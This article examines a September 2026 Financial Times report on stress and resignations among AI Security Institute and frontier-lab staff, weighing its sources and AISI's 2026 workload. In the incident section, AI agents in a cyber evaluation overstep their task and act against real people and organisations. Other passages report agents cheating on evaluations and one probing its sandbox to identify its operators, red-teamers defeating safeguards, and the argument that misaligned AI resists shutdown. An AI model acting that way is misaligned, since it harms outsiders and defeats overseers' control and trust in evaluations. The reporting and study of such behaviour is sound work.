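# The Financial Times report on AI staff resigning and taking stress leave over safety fears (September 2026)

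## The organisations, the jobs and the fears

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that health professionals had certified several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute as temporarily unfit to work because of stress. It also reported that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, had complained of similar strain or resigned. The newspaper linked their distress to a fear that AI may soon become too capable for people to control, with consequences that could include human extinction. The people who hold this fear do quite different jobs, and their employers have quite different powers.

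### The labs, AISI and METR

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. Each trains its own models, sells access to them and decides when a new one is ready for the public. Each also employs people to study the dangers of its models, so the same company pays for work that might create a hazard and for much of the work to contain it. British law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as MPs pointed out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and most developers of the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

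The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's functions among other departments. He assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to a government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

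The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Its researchers measure how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how well a company's safeguards hold up against misuse. They also test whether a model can carry out AI research, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Many of these researchers come from the industry they now examine. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, for example, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Because of this overlap, a news story that presents AISI staff and lab staff as separate witnesses to the same danger can overstate their independence.

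AISI tests models both before and after release. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). No statute obliges companies to share unreleased models, and the arrangement rests on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put it in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, after the White House asked the labs to hold them back until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, when the Trump administration dropped the request, a reversal reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October ministers confirmed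 in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models.

AISI is also not a regulator and cannot stop a release. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI does have influence. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* credits its findings with "tangible changes" to models before release, though this is the government's account of its own institute.

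METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an independent non-profit with a narrower focus. Its staff study the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. They publish much of what they find for the public, governments and companies. METR is funded mainly by donations, and AISI is one of its funders. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from frontier lab employees, but it does use free access to models that the companies provide. It has no more power than AISI to halt a release, and it also needs the labs' cooperation to see what they have not yet published.

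### Three jobs under one name

"AI researcher" can mean someone who makes models stronger, tries to make them safe, or checks them from outside. Three researchers who left their jobs in the late summer of 2026 had done different kinds of work. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. Josh Engels left a Google DeepMind team that works on reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Joe Benton had led a team at Anthropic that studied how people could supervise AI more intelligent than themselves. In *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026) noted that the men's careers and research differed, but found that they shared a worry that AI may be gaining abilities faster than people learn to understand and control it.

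Many people may share the worry, but a capability researcher such as Coxon is in an unusual position because his work makes models stronger. If he comes to believe that stronger models endanger everyone, he will see each success at work as bringing the danger closer, and he will probably feel guilty about his part in it. Psychologists call this kind of strain moral distress. A colleague who does not share the belief may still be exhausted, but from the ordinary pressures of a competitive industry.

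Safety researchers inside the labs work for companies that are trying to make models more powerful, though that is not the researchers' own aim. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of the safety researchers he knows feel that their companies are stuck in a race. If the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. He also thinks competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety. A safety researcher can therefore do good work and still see the problem grow faster than the solution. Researchers may also be uneasy that good safety work makes it easier for their employers to press ahead.

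Outside evaluators have less reason to feel complicit, since they build nothing that the labs sell, but they have little power over what they find. An evaluator at AISI may discover dangerous behaviour before the public has heard of the model, and must then rely on somebody else to act. The job depends on access that can end for diplomatic reasons, as it did in September. AISI also pays less than the private sector, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff. A company's launch date presumably limits the time for testing as well.

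These reasons why people in each job might feel strain do not establish that anyone does, but they do affect how to read a particular case. Benton and Engels both left labs for METR, so they at least kept working on the subject. Benton explained the move by saying that outsiders cannot see what happens at the frontier and that independent checks might change the companies' incentives. Someone who quits a lab to evaluate labs has decided where they can be useful. They may also be worn out, but the move is not a sign of it.

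### The argument for catastrophe

The safety fears are partly about alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers do not program a model's aims directly. They adjust the model during training until its behaviour looks right, and have to infer from that behaviour what it has learned. METR cautions that superficial attempts at alignment can produce flattery or deception instead. A model that has learned to please its testers may be hard to tell apart from one that does what they want.

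Superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than any human. Benton writes that the labs are aiming for it, and that AI agents smarter than anyone alive could arrive within a couple of years.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. People use the term in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, AI speeds up the work of human developers. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that this was already happening and that there was evidence it had made development faster. They kept the term itself for the stronger sense, in which AI builds more capable AI "without any human involvement", and called it highly uncertain whether things would go that far. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026,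 and the transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He was less guarded in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where he said that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

The argument linking these ideas to extinction is roughly this. AI systems will probably come to do most of what people can do, including AI research. Once they do the research, progress may accelerate until people can no longer follow it or check each new system before it helps build the next. Nobody yet has a method known to align a system more capable than its overseers. AISI's directors wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So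 one of these systems may end up with goals that conflict with human interests.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to gain by acquiring power and by preventing people from switching it off or correcting it, even if it hated no one. If it is also much more capable than they are, it may succeed. People could then lose control of their future for good, or die because the system's plans don't allow for their survival.

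Those who accept the argument doubt that people would stop before it came to that, because in the race Benton describes, any company that slows down alone expects to be overtaken. METR adds that decision-makers might also fail to see the danger coming.

Every step is open to dispute. Progress might slow because computing power or good ideas run short, even with AI doing the research. Alignment methods might improve along with the models, particularly if AI helps to develop them. Liu reports this argument from people who favour faster development, who also expect large gains in medicine and science and fear that restraint would hand the lead to less scrupulous competitors. Much of the deceptive or evasive behaviour that researchers have observed came from tests they had deliberately made extreme, and Liu cautions against inferring from it that humanity faces extinction within a few years.

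A person can accept only part of the argument. AISI's directors wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were highly uncertain even about that, and in the passages Burnham quoted they wrote of harm rather than extinction. Benton wrote that humanity might not survive. Neither position is a prediction that everyone will die. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Someone with that estimate may well think survival is more likely and still find the risk terrifying, much as a passenger would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

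### Three claims

A story about frightened and exhausted AI staff encourages readers to accept together that the staff are under strain, that fear about AI causes the strain, and that the fear is justified. But the strain could have other causes, and the fear could cause strain without being justified.

A doctor might sign an evaluator off work after she has spent three months of weekends testing a new model. If the hours alone made her ill, and three months of testing payroll software would have done the same, then fear about AI was not the cause. If instead the hours were reasonable and she stopped sleeping because of what she saw in the results, then fear did make her ill, but the model might still be far less dangerous than she believes. The fear could also be justified even if nobody at the institute were losing sleep over it.

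Sickness records and surveys can show that staff are under strain, if they cover enough people and there is a sensible comparison group. The cause is harder to establish because several possible causes occurred at around the same time. In the second half of 2026, AISI changed departments, lost access to new models for 17 days and faced a run of increasingly capable systems, and any of these could have made the work more stressful. Causes can also combine, and exhaustion may itself make a person more pessimistic about the future.

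Whether the fear is justified depends on the AI systems and how well their developers can control them. The staff's distress is indirect evidence, and only to the extent that they know something about those systems that outsiders do not.

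## The Financial Times report and its sources

The Financial Times headlined its article "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". Lee Won-ji (이원지, 2026), who summarised it for the Korean newspaper ETNews in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), dates it to 22 September 2026. Lucy Fisher, who reported the story, also described it in a public post. This account relies on Fisher's post and other outlets' coverage rather than the article itself, which may contain figures, quotations or caveats that they left out.

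The Financial Times used "AI staff" in its headline to cover people at a government institute and three companies. It had different evidence for its claims about each organization.

| Claim | About whom | Basis, according to other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Several staff took leave because of stress and had counselling | AISI | The newspaper's own statement, with no separate source |
| Morale is low and staff are burning out | AISI | Four people with knowledge of the matter |
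| Tight schedules for testing unreleased models are one cause | AISI | The same four people |
| Alarm at the pace and abilities of AI is another cause, especially among cyber and biology staff | AISI | The same four people |
| Researchers are under similar strain | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Complaints that researchers made in public |
| Researchers have left over their concerns | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Public resignations |

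### Leave and counselling at AISI

The sick leave is the most concrete claim in the story, and the accounts report it only at AISI, not at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Lee's headline gives the impression that the people building frontier models were falling ill, because it describes AI developers taking sick leave and quitting one after another. The article itself places the leave at AISI, which tests other organisations' models.

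The accounts also differ slightly on leave and counselling. Fisher wrote that multiple staff had taken leave and had counselling, while Lee wrote that several had taken leave or had counselling. Under either wording, some may have had counselling without taking leave, since Fisher's "and" need not mean that each person did both. The number who took leave could therefore be smaller than "several" suggests.

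The medical certificates give some indication of severity, since a British employee normally needs one only after more than a week of illness. This suggests the absences lasted more than a few days. Lee's article uses a general Korean term for a leave of absence, which does not imply a certificate, but the headline uses the term for sick leave.

### Overwork and alarm

According to Lee, the four people described a series of intensive tests before the release of new models, and a technology that was spreading faster than expected while its abilities rose steeply. Staff who work on cyber security and biology were reportedly the most alarmed.

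AISI could relieve overwork by hiring more people, testing fewer models or getting them earlier. A lighter timetable would help someone frightened by the test results much less. Only alarm at the results supports the claim that fear about AI is making people ill, so a summary that leaves out the overwork, as the newspaper's headline does, makes the story look stronger than it is.

Overwork and alarm are hard to separate because rapid progress contributes to both. When companies release stronger models more often, evaluators have less time to test each one and more reason to worry about what they find. Cyber staff might be more alarmed than their colleagues because of the results they see, or more tired because they have more to test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real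 people and organisations. The accounts of the article do not connect the incident with anybody's leave.

It is also unclear exactly what alarmed the staff. Biology staff study whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. As with cyberattacks, the danger comes mainly from people misusing an AI system that does as they ask. An evaluator could find such misuse terrifying and give little thought to superintelligence or human extinction, and the headline's "threat to society" could refer to either worry. The reported alarm at AISI is therefore weak evidence that its staff accept the whole argument for catastrophe.

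### Public complaints at the companies

For its reporting on the companies, the newspaper relied on researchers' public statements and actions. The accounts do not list the statements it used, but researchers had made many by September. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had collected several in February. Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, had written on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The same week, one researcher left OpenAI citing ethical concerns, and another left Anthropic, in part to write poetry.

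In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. Two days later, Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic. Both statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That week, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had warned that AI companies were gambling with lives.

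Public statements like these have an advantage over anonymous briefing because a reader can find the original post, see who wrote it and check whether a journalist has exaggerated it. The writer has also risked their reputation, and perhaps their career, by posting it. But most of these statements are about AI, and they reveal little about the writers' health, since a healthy person could hold the same views. Pham's sentence expresses fear but doesn't mention illness or exhaustion, and Pachocki was arguing about how the industry should behave.

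On 5 October, New York magazine published interviews with eight former employees of the three companies. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarises them. The eight had left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some opposed military work, and others thought they could do better research on unemployment and social change outside a company. Counting every resignation as a case of distress would misdescribe several of them.

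The essay argues that such researchers had known about the risks all along, that some joined because of them, and that they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. If that is right, fear alone cannot explain why they left when they did, since they were already worried when they joined.

### What four unnamed people can establish

Newspapers use "people with knowledge of the matter" for sources whose positions they have agreed not to describe. The phrase could cover a staff member who was ill, a colleague, a manager or an official elsewhere in government who had heard about it. The reporters presumably knew which and could ask each person how they knew, but readers have to trust that they asked.

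Four such people are good evidence that cases exist. In an organisation of AISI's size, colleagues notice when someone is away for weeks, and a few of them usually hear why. If there were no cases, all four people would have to be mistaken or lying about something AISI could check against its own records. The accounts do not identify who told the newspaper about the leave, but the most likely source is the people who described the burnout.

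That still falls some way short of four independent observations. The sources may know one another, and may all have had the same two or three absent colleagues in mind. Staff who talk to a journalist about morale are probably unhappier than those who do not. Some may hope that publicity will bring more staff, better pay or stricter laws on AI. Even if the sources are honest, their accounts may be a poor guide to how everyone else at the institute feels.

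The accounts give the number of cases only as "several" or "multiple". The AI Security Institute (AISI) has at least 100 technical staff, so three cases would be at most 3% of them and ten cases at most 10%. The share of the whole institute, which also has policy, operations and strategy teams, would be lower. The accounts also do not date any of the absences, and three people falling ill in one month would be a much worse sign than three in two years. It is unclear whether the absences began before or after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July.

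The severity of these cases is almost as uncertain. The accounts include no diagnoses, and counselling can mean one conversation or a year of treatment, so readers cannot tell whether these were short absences or serious illnesses. The newspaper may have had a good reason to be vague, because a date and a team could be enough to identify someone in a workplace this small.

The sources are weakest on why staff became ill. A colleague may know that someone is off sick and may have heard them complain about deadlines or a frightening test result, but is much less likely to know about a failing marriage or a history of depression. People who are ill can also be wrong about the reason. The four sources can report what staff say is wearing them down, but their accounts do not show how much each pressure contributed.

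Dated records might help to separate the causes. If tight schedules were the main cause, some staff should have felt relief during September's gap in access to new models, unless managers filled it with other work. If alarm was the main cause, the gap might have made things worse, because the companies were still developing models that AISI could not examine.

Sources can have good reasons to stay anonymous. Illness is private, and AISI staff work for a government that restricts what officials may tell the press. Company employees may have other reasons to keep quiet. In October, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). They were describing their own dispute with the company and spoke after the Financial Times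 article, so their case cannot explain why its sources withheld their names. But if many employees share their concern, public complaints will understate the unease inside the companies.

### Replies to the report

No reply to the article from AISI, the Cabinet Office or any of the three companies has been found. The article itself may include one, since British newspapers normally ask for comment before they publish claims of this kind. The government published news about AISI the following day, but on another subject. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new post for AISI's chief technology officer, who also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

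The lack of a reply is poor evidence of whether the story was accurate or exaggerated. Employers rarely discuss their staff's health, and a statement about a handful of cases could identify the people concerned.

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, went on the record about the danger in November, when they wrote to the prime minister. Their warning makes it easier to believe that some of their staff were alarmed in September, but it does not show that the alarm had made anyone ill.

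## AISI's work and working conditions in 2026

The four people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the strain at AISI on tight testing schedules and alarm at what AI could do. Both explanations can be partly checked against AISI's write-ups of many of its tests, ministers' answers to questions about the institute, and an annual report from the department that ran it until July. Officials want the institute to look capable, so they are more likely to understate problems in these documents than to invent them.

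### From access to report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first chooses which models to test. In 2024 it said it had focused on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. The developer then gives the testers access, sometimes to an unfinished version. The testers may also switch off some of the model's safety filters to find out what it could do without them. They do not learn how the company trained it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

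Different teams look for different dangers. Members of a red team act as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards. The New York Times described four of them pressing a chatbot for instructions to make a biological weapon. It refused at first but complied after their software sent it thousands of automated prompts.

Cyber testers give an AI agent a challenge on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and let it work through many steps on its own. They repeat the test because an agent may fail one attempt and succeed at the next. The AI Security Institute reported that a single exercise in July 2026, which compared two ranges, took 122 runs with seven models.

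A model's test result depends partly on how much computing power the testers allow. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's posts, includes a finding from the summer of 2026 that agents can solve harder tasks when testers raise the usual limits. A team with a launch date may therefore have to cut its runs short and risk underrating the model. AISI has since released software that stops a test once the estimate is steady enough, so that testers can use their computing power where they are still unsure.

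After the runs, the testers can search the transcripts with software and read the important ones themselves. They send any problems they find to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. AISI publishes some of its results and gives others only to certain government agencies and companies.

AISI has published examples of how long its testing takes, but no standard timetable. In the spring of 2026, the red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April, AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. Six days is quick for a public assessment of such a model, but AISI may have had access before the announcement, so the testing could have taken longer.

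The number of models tested is also vague. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, put the total at more than 30 since AISI began (Beaumont, 2025). That works out at a little over one a month. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the same total in its annual report for the year to March (DSIT, 2026).

AISI's posts name at least eight models that it tested and reported on between April and September 2026. They include Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. Others, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so AISI could test them after release without a deadline from the developer. There is no published total for the year, but it is probably higher, since AISI keeps much of its work private. The list shows that new models arrived steadily, but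 it is too incomplete to establish whether they arrived faster than in 2025.

### The July incident and the pause

AISI faced other demands over the summer, starting with the move to the Cabinet Office in July. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. He asked ministers to make sure AISI kept up its momentum. His warning was a forecast and does not show that the move disrupted anyone's work.

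On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. They found that AI agents had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour, and AISI made it public in early August.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) traced 19 unsanctioned actions to 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate was therefore about one run in five, although most of the activity belonged to one connected effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, so the public could not have used the models in that form.

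AISI's investigators found no resulting harm. They could not tell how far the agent had understood that its targets were real, and they warned against drawing conclusions about ordinary use from a few events in unusual conditions. But AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and that the behaviour had gone further than it had anticipated. The incident supports the report of alarm at AISI. It involved AI acting outside its instructions, whereas much of the institute's other work concerns people misusing AI.

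The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Staff who had designed or approved the tests may have felt responsible for what happened to strangers. They also faced public scrutiny, including from colleagues elsewhere in government, who could read about the incident within days in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) on the news site Civil Service World. Guilt or embarrassment over a mistake at work is a possible cause of stress, and it is not quite the same as overwork or fear of AI.

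The incident also created a lot of work for staff, who reviewed every run in the exercise, contacted the people affected and began auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour. They also had to work out the scope of an independent review with METR. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Several teams worked on these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 October, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase and could resume most evaluation activity.

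The pause had lasted about eight weeks when the Financial Times published its article on 22 September. Some cyber staff must have had fewer tests to run, but they had urgent repairs to finish before the highest-risk tests could restart.

AISI published less over the same period. It lists six posts in July before the incident, but only one between its incident report and 28 September, compared with four in the same weeks of 2025. This is consistent with managers moving people from research to repairs, though a pause in testing also leaves less to write about.

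The newspaper's sources blamed overwork on tight timetables for testing unreleased models, but AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests for August and most of September. The sources may have been describing the spring and early summer, when Mythos and GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks of each other, or other kinds of test that could continue during the pause. The demands on staff were real in either case, but by September many of them came from AISI's own incident.

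In a letter to AISI's director on 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had still not confirmed a meeting requested in July, almost two months earlier (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The MPs wanted to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. AISI might well have been too overstretched to reply, but the delay might also have been because it was changing departments or did not want to attend.

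AISI's loss of access to new models probably came too late to explain the reported leave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link to a Politico story of 24 September about the White House's request and a Telegraph story of 11 October about its reversal. Those dates are 17 days apart, the same length as the gap in access, so AISI seems to have lost access around two days after the Financial Times article.

### What the cyber, biology and chemistry teams found

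The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' progress in hacking partly by the length of the tasks they can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 AISI reported that it was doubling "every few months", that the pace had quickened, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

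If models can manage one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every eight months, they will manage tasks of just under three hours a year from now. If it doubles every four months, they will manage eight-hour tasks. AISI's estimate applies to a narrow set of cyber tasks, which are easier than attacking a well-defended organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

The cyber ranges are closer to a real attack because an agent has to link many steps. In one simulation, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. AISI had found a significant improvement on such simulations in Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish.

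AISI ran another experiment in April, putting an AI agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

In July, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret. It also found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model and run it outside the original developer's control. More reassuringly, AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a new model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American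 models on cyber ability.

Cyber staff probably had more bad news by the time the article appeared. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions like those in the summer incident more often than earlier OpenAI models did, though only in simulations. Staff may have seen those results some days earlier. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had since beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. That result came too late to alarm anyone in September, but it suggests that the jump in scores that had worried the cyber team was not temporary.

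AISI has published much less about biology and chemistry. Its best figures are from the end of 2025, when models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%, having first matched it in 2024. Models were also getting better at helping people with laboratory work in real time. Besides good answers, a would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, but lack of skill becomes less of a barrier if a model can guide an inexperienced person through the laboratory work.

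The institute's list of posts shows none specifically on biology or chemistry in 2026 until 26 October, a month after the newspaper's article. One of the two posts that day was about protein models, AI systems trained on biological data. AISI found that developers could make open-weight versions safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but that a user might be able to undo the protection with further training. The other post described a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection than expected.

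Outsiders can therefore compare the cyber staff's reported alarm with a run of published results, which fit it well. The biology staff's alarm is much harder to check. AISI has good reason to keep dangerous biological findings private, and its staff may have seen worse than it published. They may equally have been reacting to the results of late 2025, or to how easily their red-team colleagues defeated safeguards. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, but Beaumont wrote that safeguards had been improving along with capabilities.

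### Staff, money and pay

The technical team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people by March 2026. The New York Times reported in May that AISI had roughly 100 employees, a figure that may have covered only the technical staff. In October, AISI was still describing itself as "scaling quickly".

Ministers have disclosed less about resources. In March a member of the Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity. The minister's answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described its partnerships abroad but gave no figures for staff or funding.

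DSIT published a research budget that includes £240 million for AISI over the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI gives as its annual funding, and inflation will reduce its value. The two figures may cover different kinds of spending, so they don't prove a cut, but there is no sign that the budget will grow in step with the models AISI has to test. AISI is still well funded by government standards, as its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

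Pay is a bigger difficulty. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

People who accept much lower pay to work at AISI probably care more about the dangers of AI than most researchers do. Some of the alarm at the institute may therefore come from concerns that staff held before they joined, which the test results may only have strengthened. Low pay can also add to the strain on staff, because the institute will struggle to replace an exhausted specialist whom a company would pay many times as much.

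The government has loosened its normal hiring rules to help AISI recruit. AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024 because it wanted "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields", according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute's head of testing joined in April 2025 under an exception for temporary appointments, with approval for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Someone on such a contract may leave when it ends without being unhappy, so even a high number of departures from AISI would be weak evidence of distress.

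AISI does not give the number of departures or vacancies on its staff pages. At least one senior post was open in mid-2026, when the Civil Service advertised for a *Chief Research Officer* at the institute. The post may have been new, so the advert does not show that anyone had left.

Beaumont was AISI's interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete was director by early September. De Zoete had been in the job for a few months at most when the newspaper's article appeared, and he took over in the same period as the incident and the move to the Cabinet Office. New managers can relieve pressure on staff, but they also tend to change priorities while people are still working on the old ones.

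Within weeks of the reports of burnout, AISI staff faced new duties and public doubt about their organisation. On 22 September, the day the article appeared, Burnham committed Britain to working towards standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. AISI took on a central part of this work, which it described in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House magazine, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

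### Official evidence on morale

There is little direct official evidence about how staff felt, and most of it predates the summer. DSIT's register of principal risks once included a decline in the department's "organisational resilience", and managers were to watch for signs such as more absence and higher demand for wellbeing support. DSIT closed that risk during the year to March 2026, which suggests that senior officials no longer considered it one of their most serious concerns. In the same year, DSIT added a risk that poor prioritisation would damage "continuity and morale", so some concern remained. Neither entry is specific to AISI, which was a small part of the department.

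Beaumont was more positive about the institute itself, writing in December 2025 that the energy and camaraderie he had seen there gave him confidence. A director can be expected to praise his staff in a year-end review, though he may have been right at the time. He wrote this four months before Mythos and seven months before the incident.

In May, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with governments. This is good evidence that she was worried about the pace of AI, but people use the phrase about anything they take seriously, so it is no evidence that she slept badly.

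The four sources' description of AISI as a place with heavy demands and alarming results is therefore credible. That doesn't establish whether those conditions made anyone ill, because people respond differently to the same work. One evaluator who spent August building new safety controls may have ended the month exhausted and frightened, while another may have been relieved to have a problem she could fix.

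## What researchers who resigned in 2026 said

The AISI staff who went on leave are anonymous, but several researchers who resigned from the companies explained their decisions under their own names. Seven of them gave enough detail to compare: Mrinank Sharma, Zoë Hitzig, Jacob Coxon, Joe Benton, Josh Engels, David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh. Robinson and Zarkesh published their accounts after the Financial Times article, so the newspaper could have drawn on only the other five.

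People had resigned publicly from OpenAI over safety before. In 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left the company, where they jointly led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders had reached a breaking point. Sutskever did not publicly criticise the company's approach to safety, according to Fortune (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and that only about 16 remained by August. He said the others had been "individually giving up", which could mean exhaustion, but he has since complained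 mostly about the company's leaders.

### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He had joined in 2023, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He had also written an early safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use.

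Sharma posted a two-page letter with footnotes, and news outlets focused on his warning that "the world is in peril". In the next sentence, quoted in Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*, he wrote that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He came closest to giving one when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that staff faced pressure to set aside what mattered most to them.

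That could describe moral distress, or what a thoughtful person would notice at any company with rivals and sales targets. Sharma wrote that he continuously found himself "reckoning with our situation", so it evidently weighed on him, but the quoted passages do not mention illness or exhaustion. He gave up a senior research job and planned to study poetry, perhaps to recover from the job or simply because he wanted to write poems.

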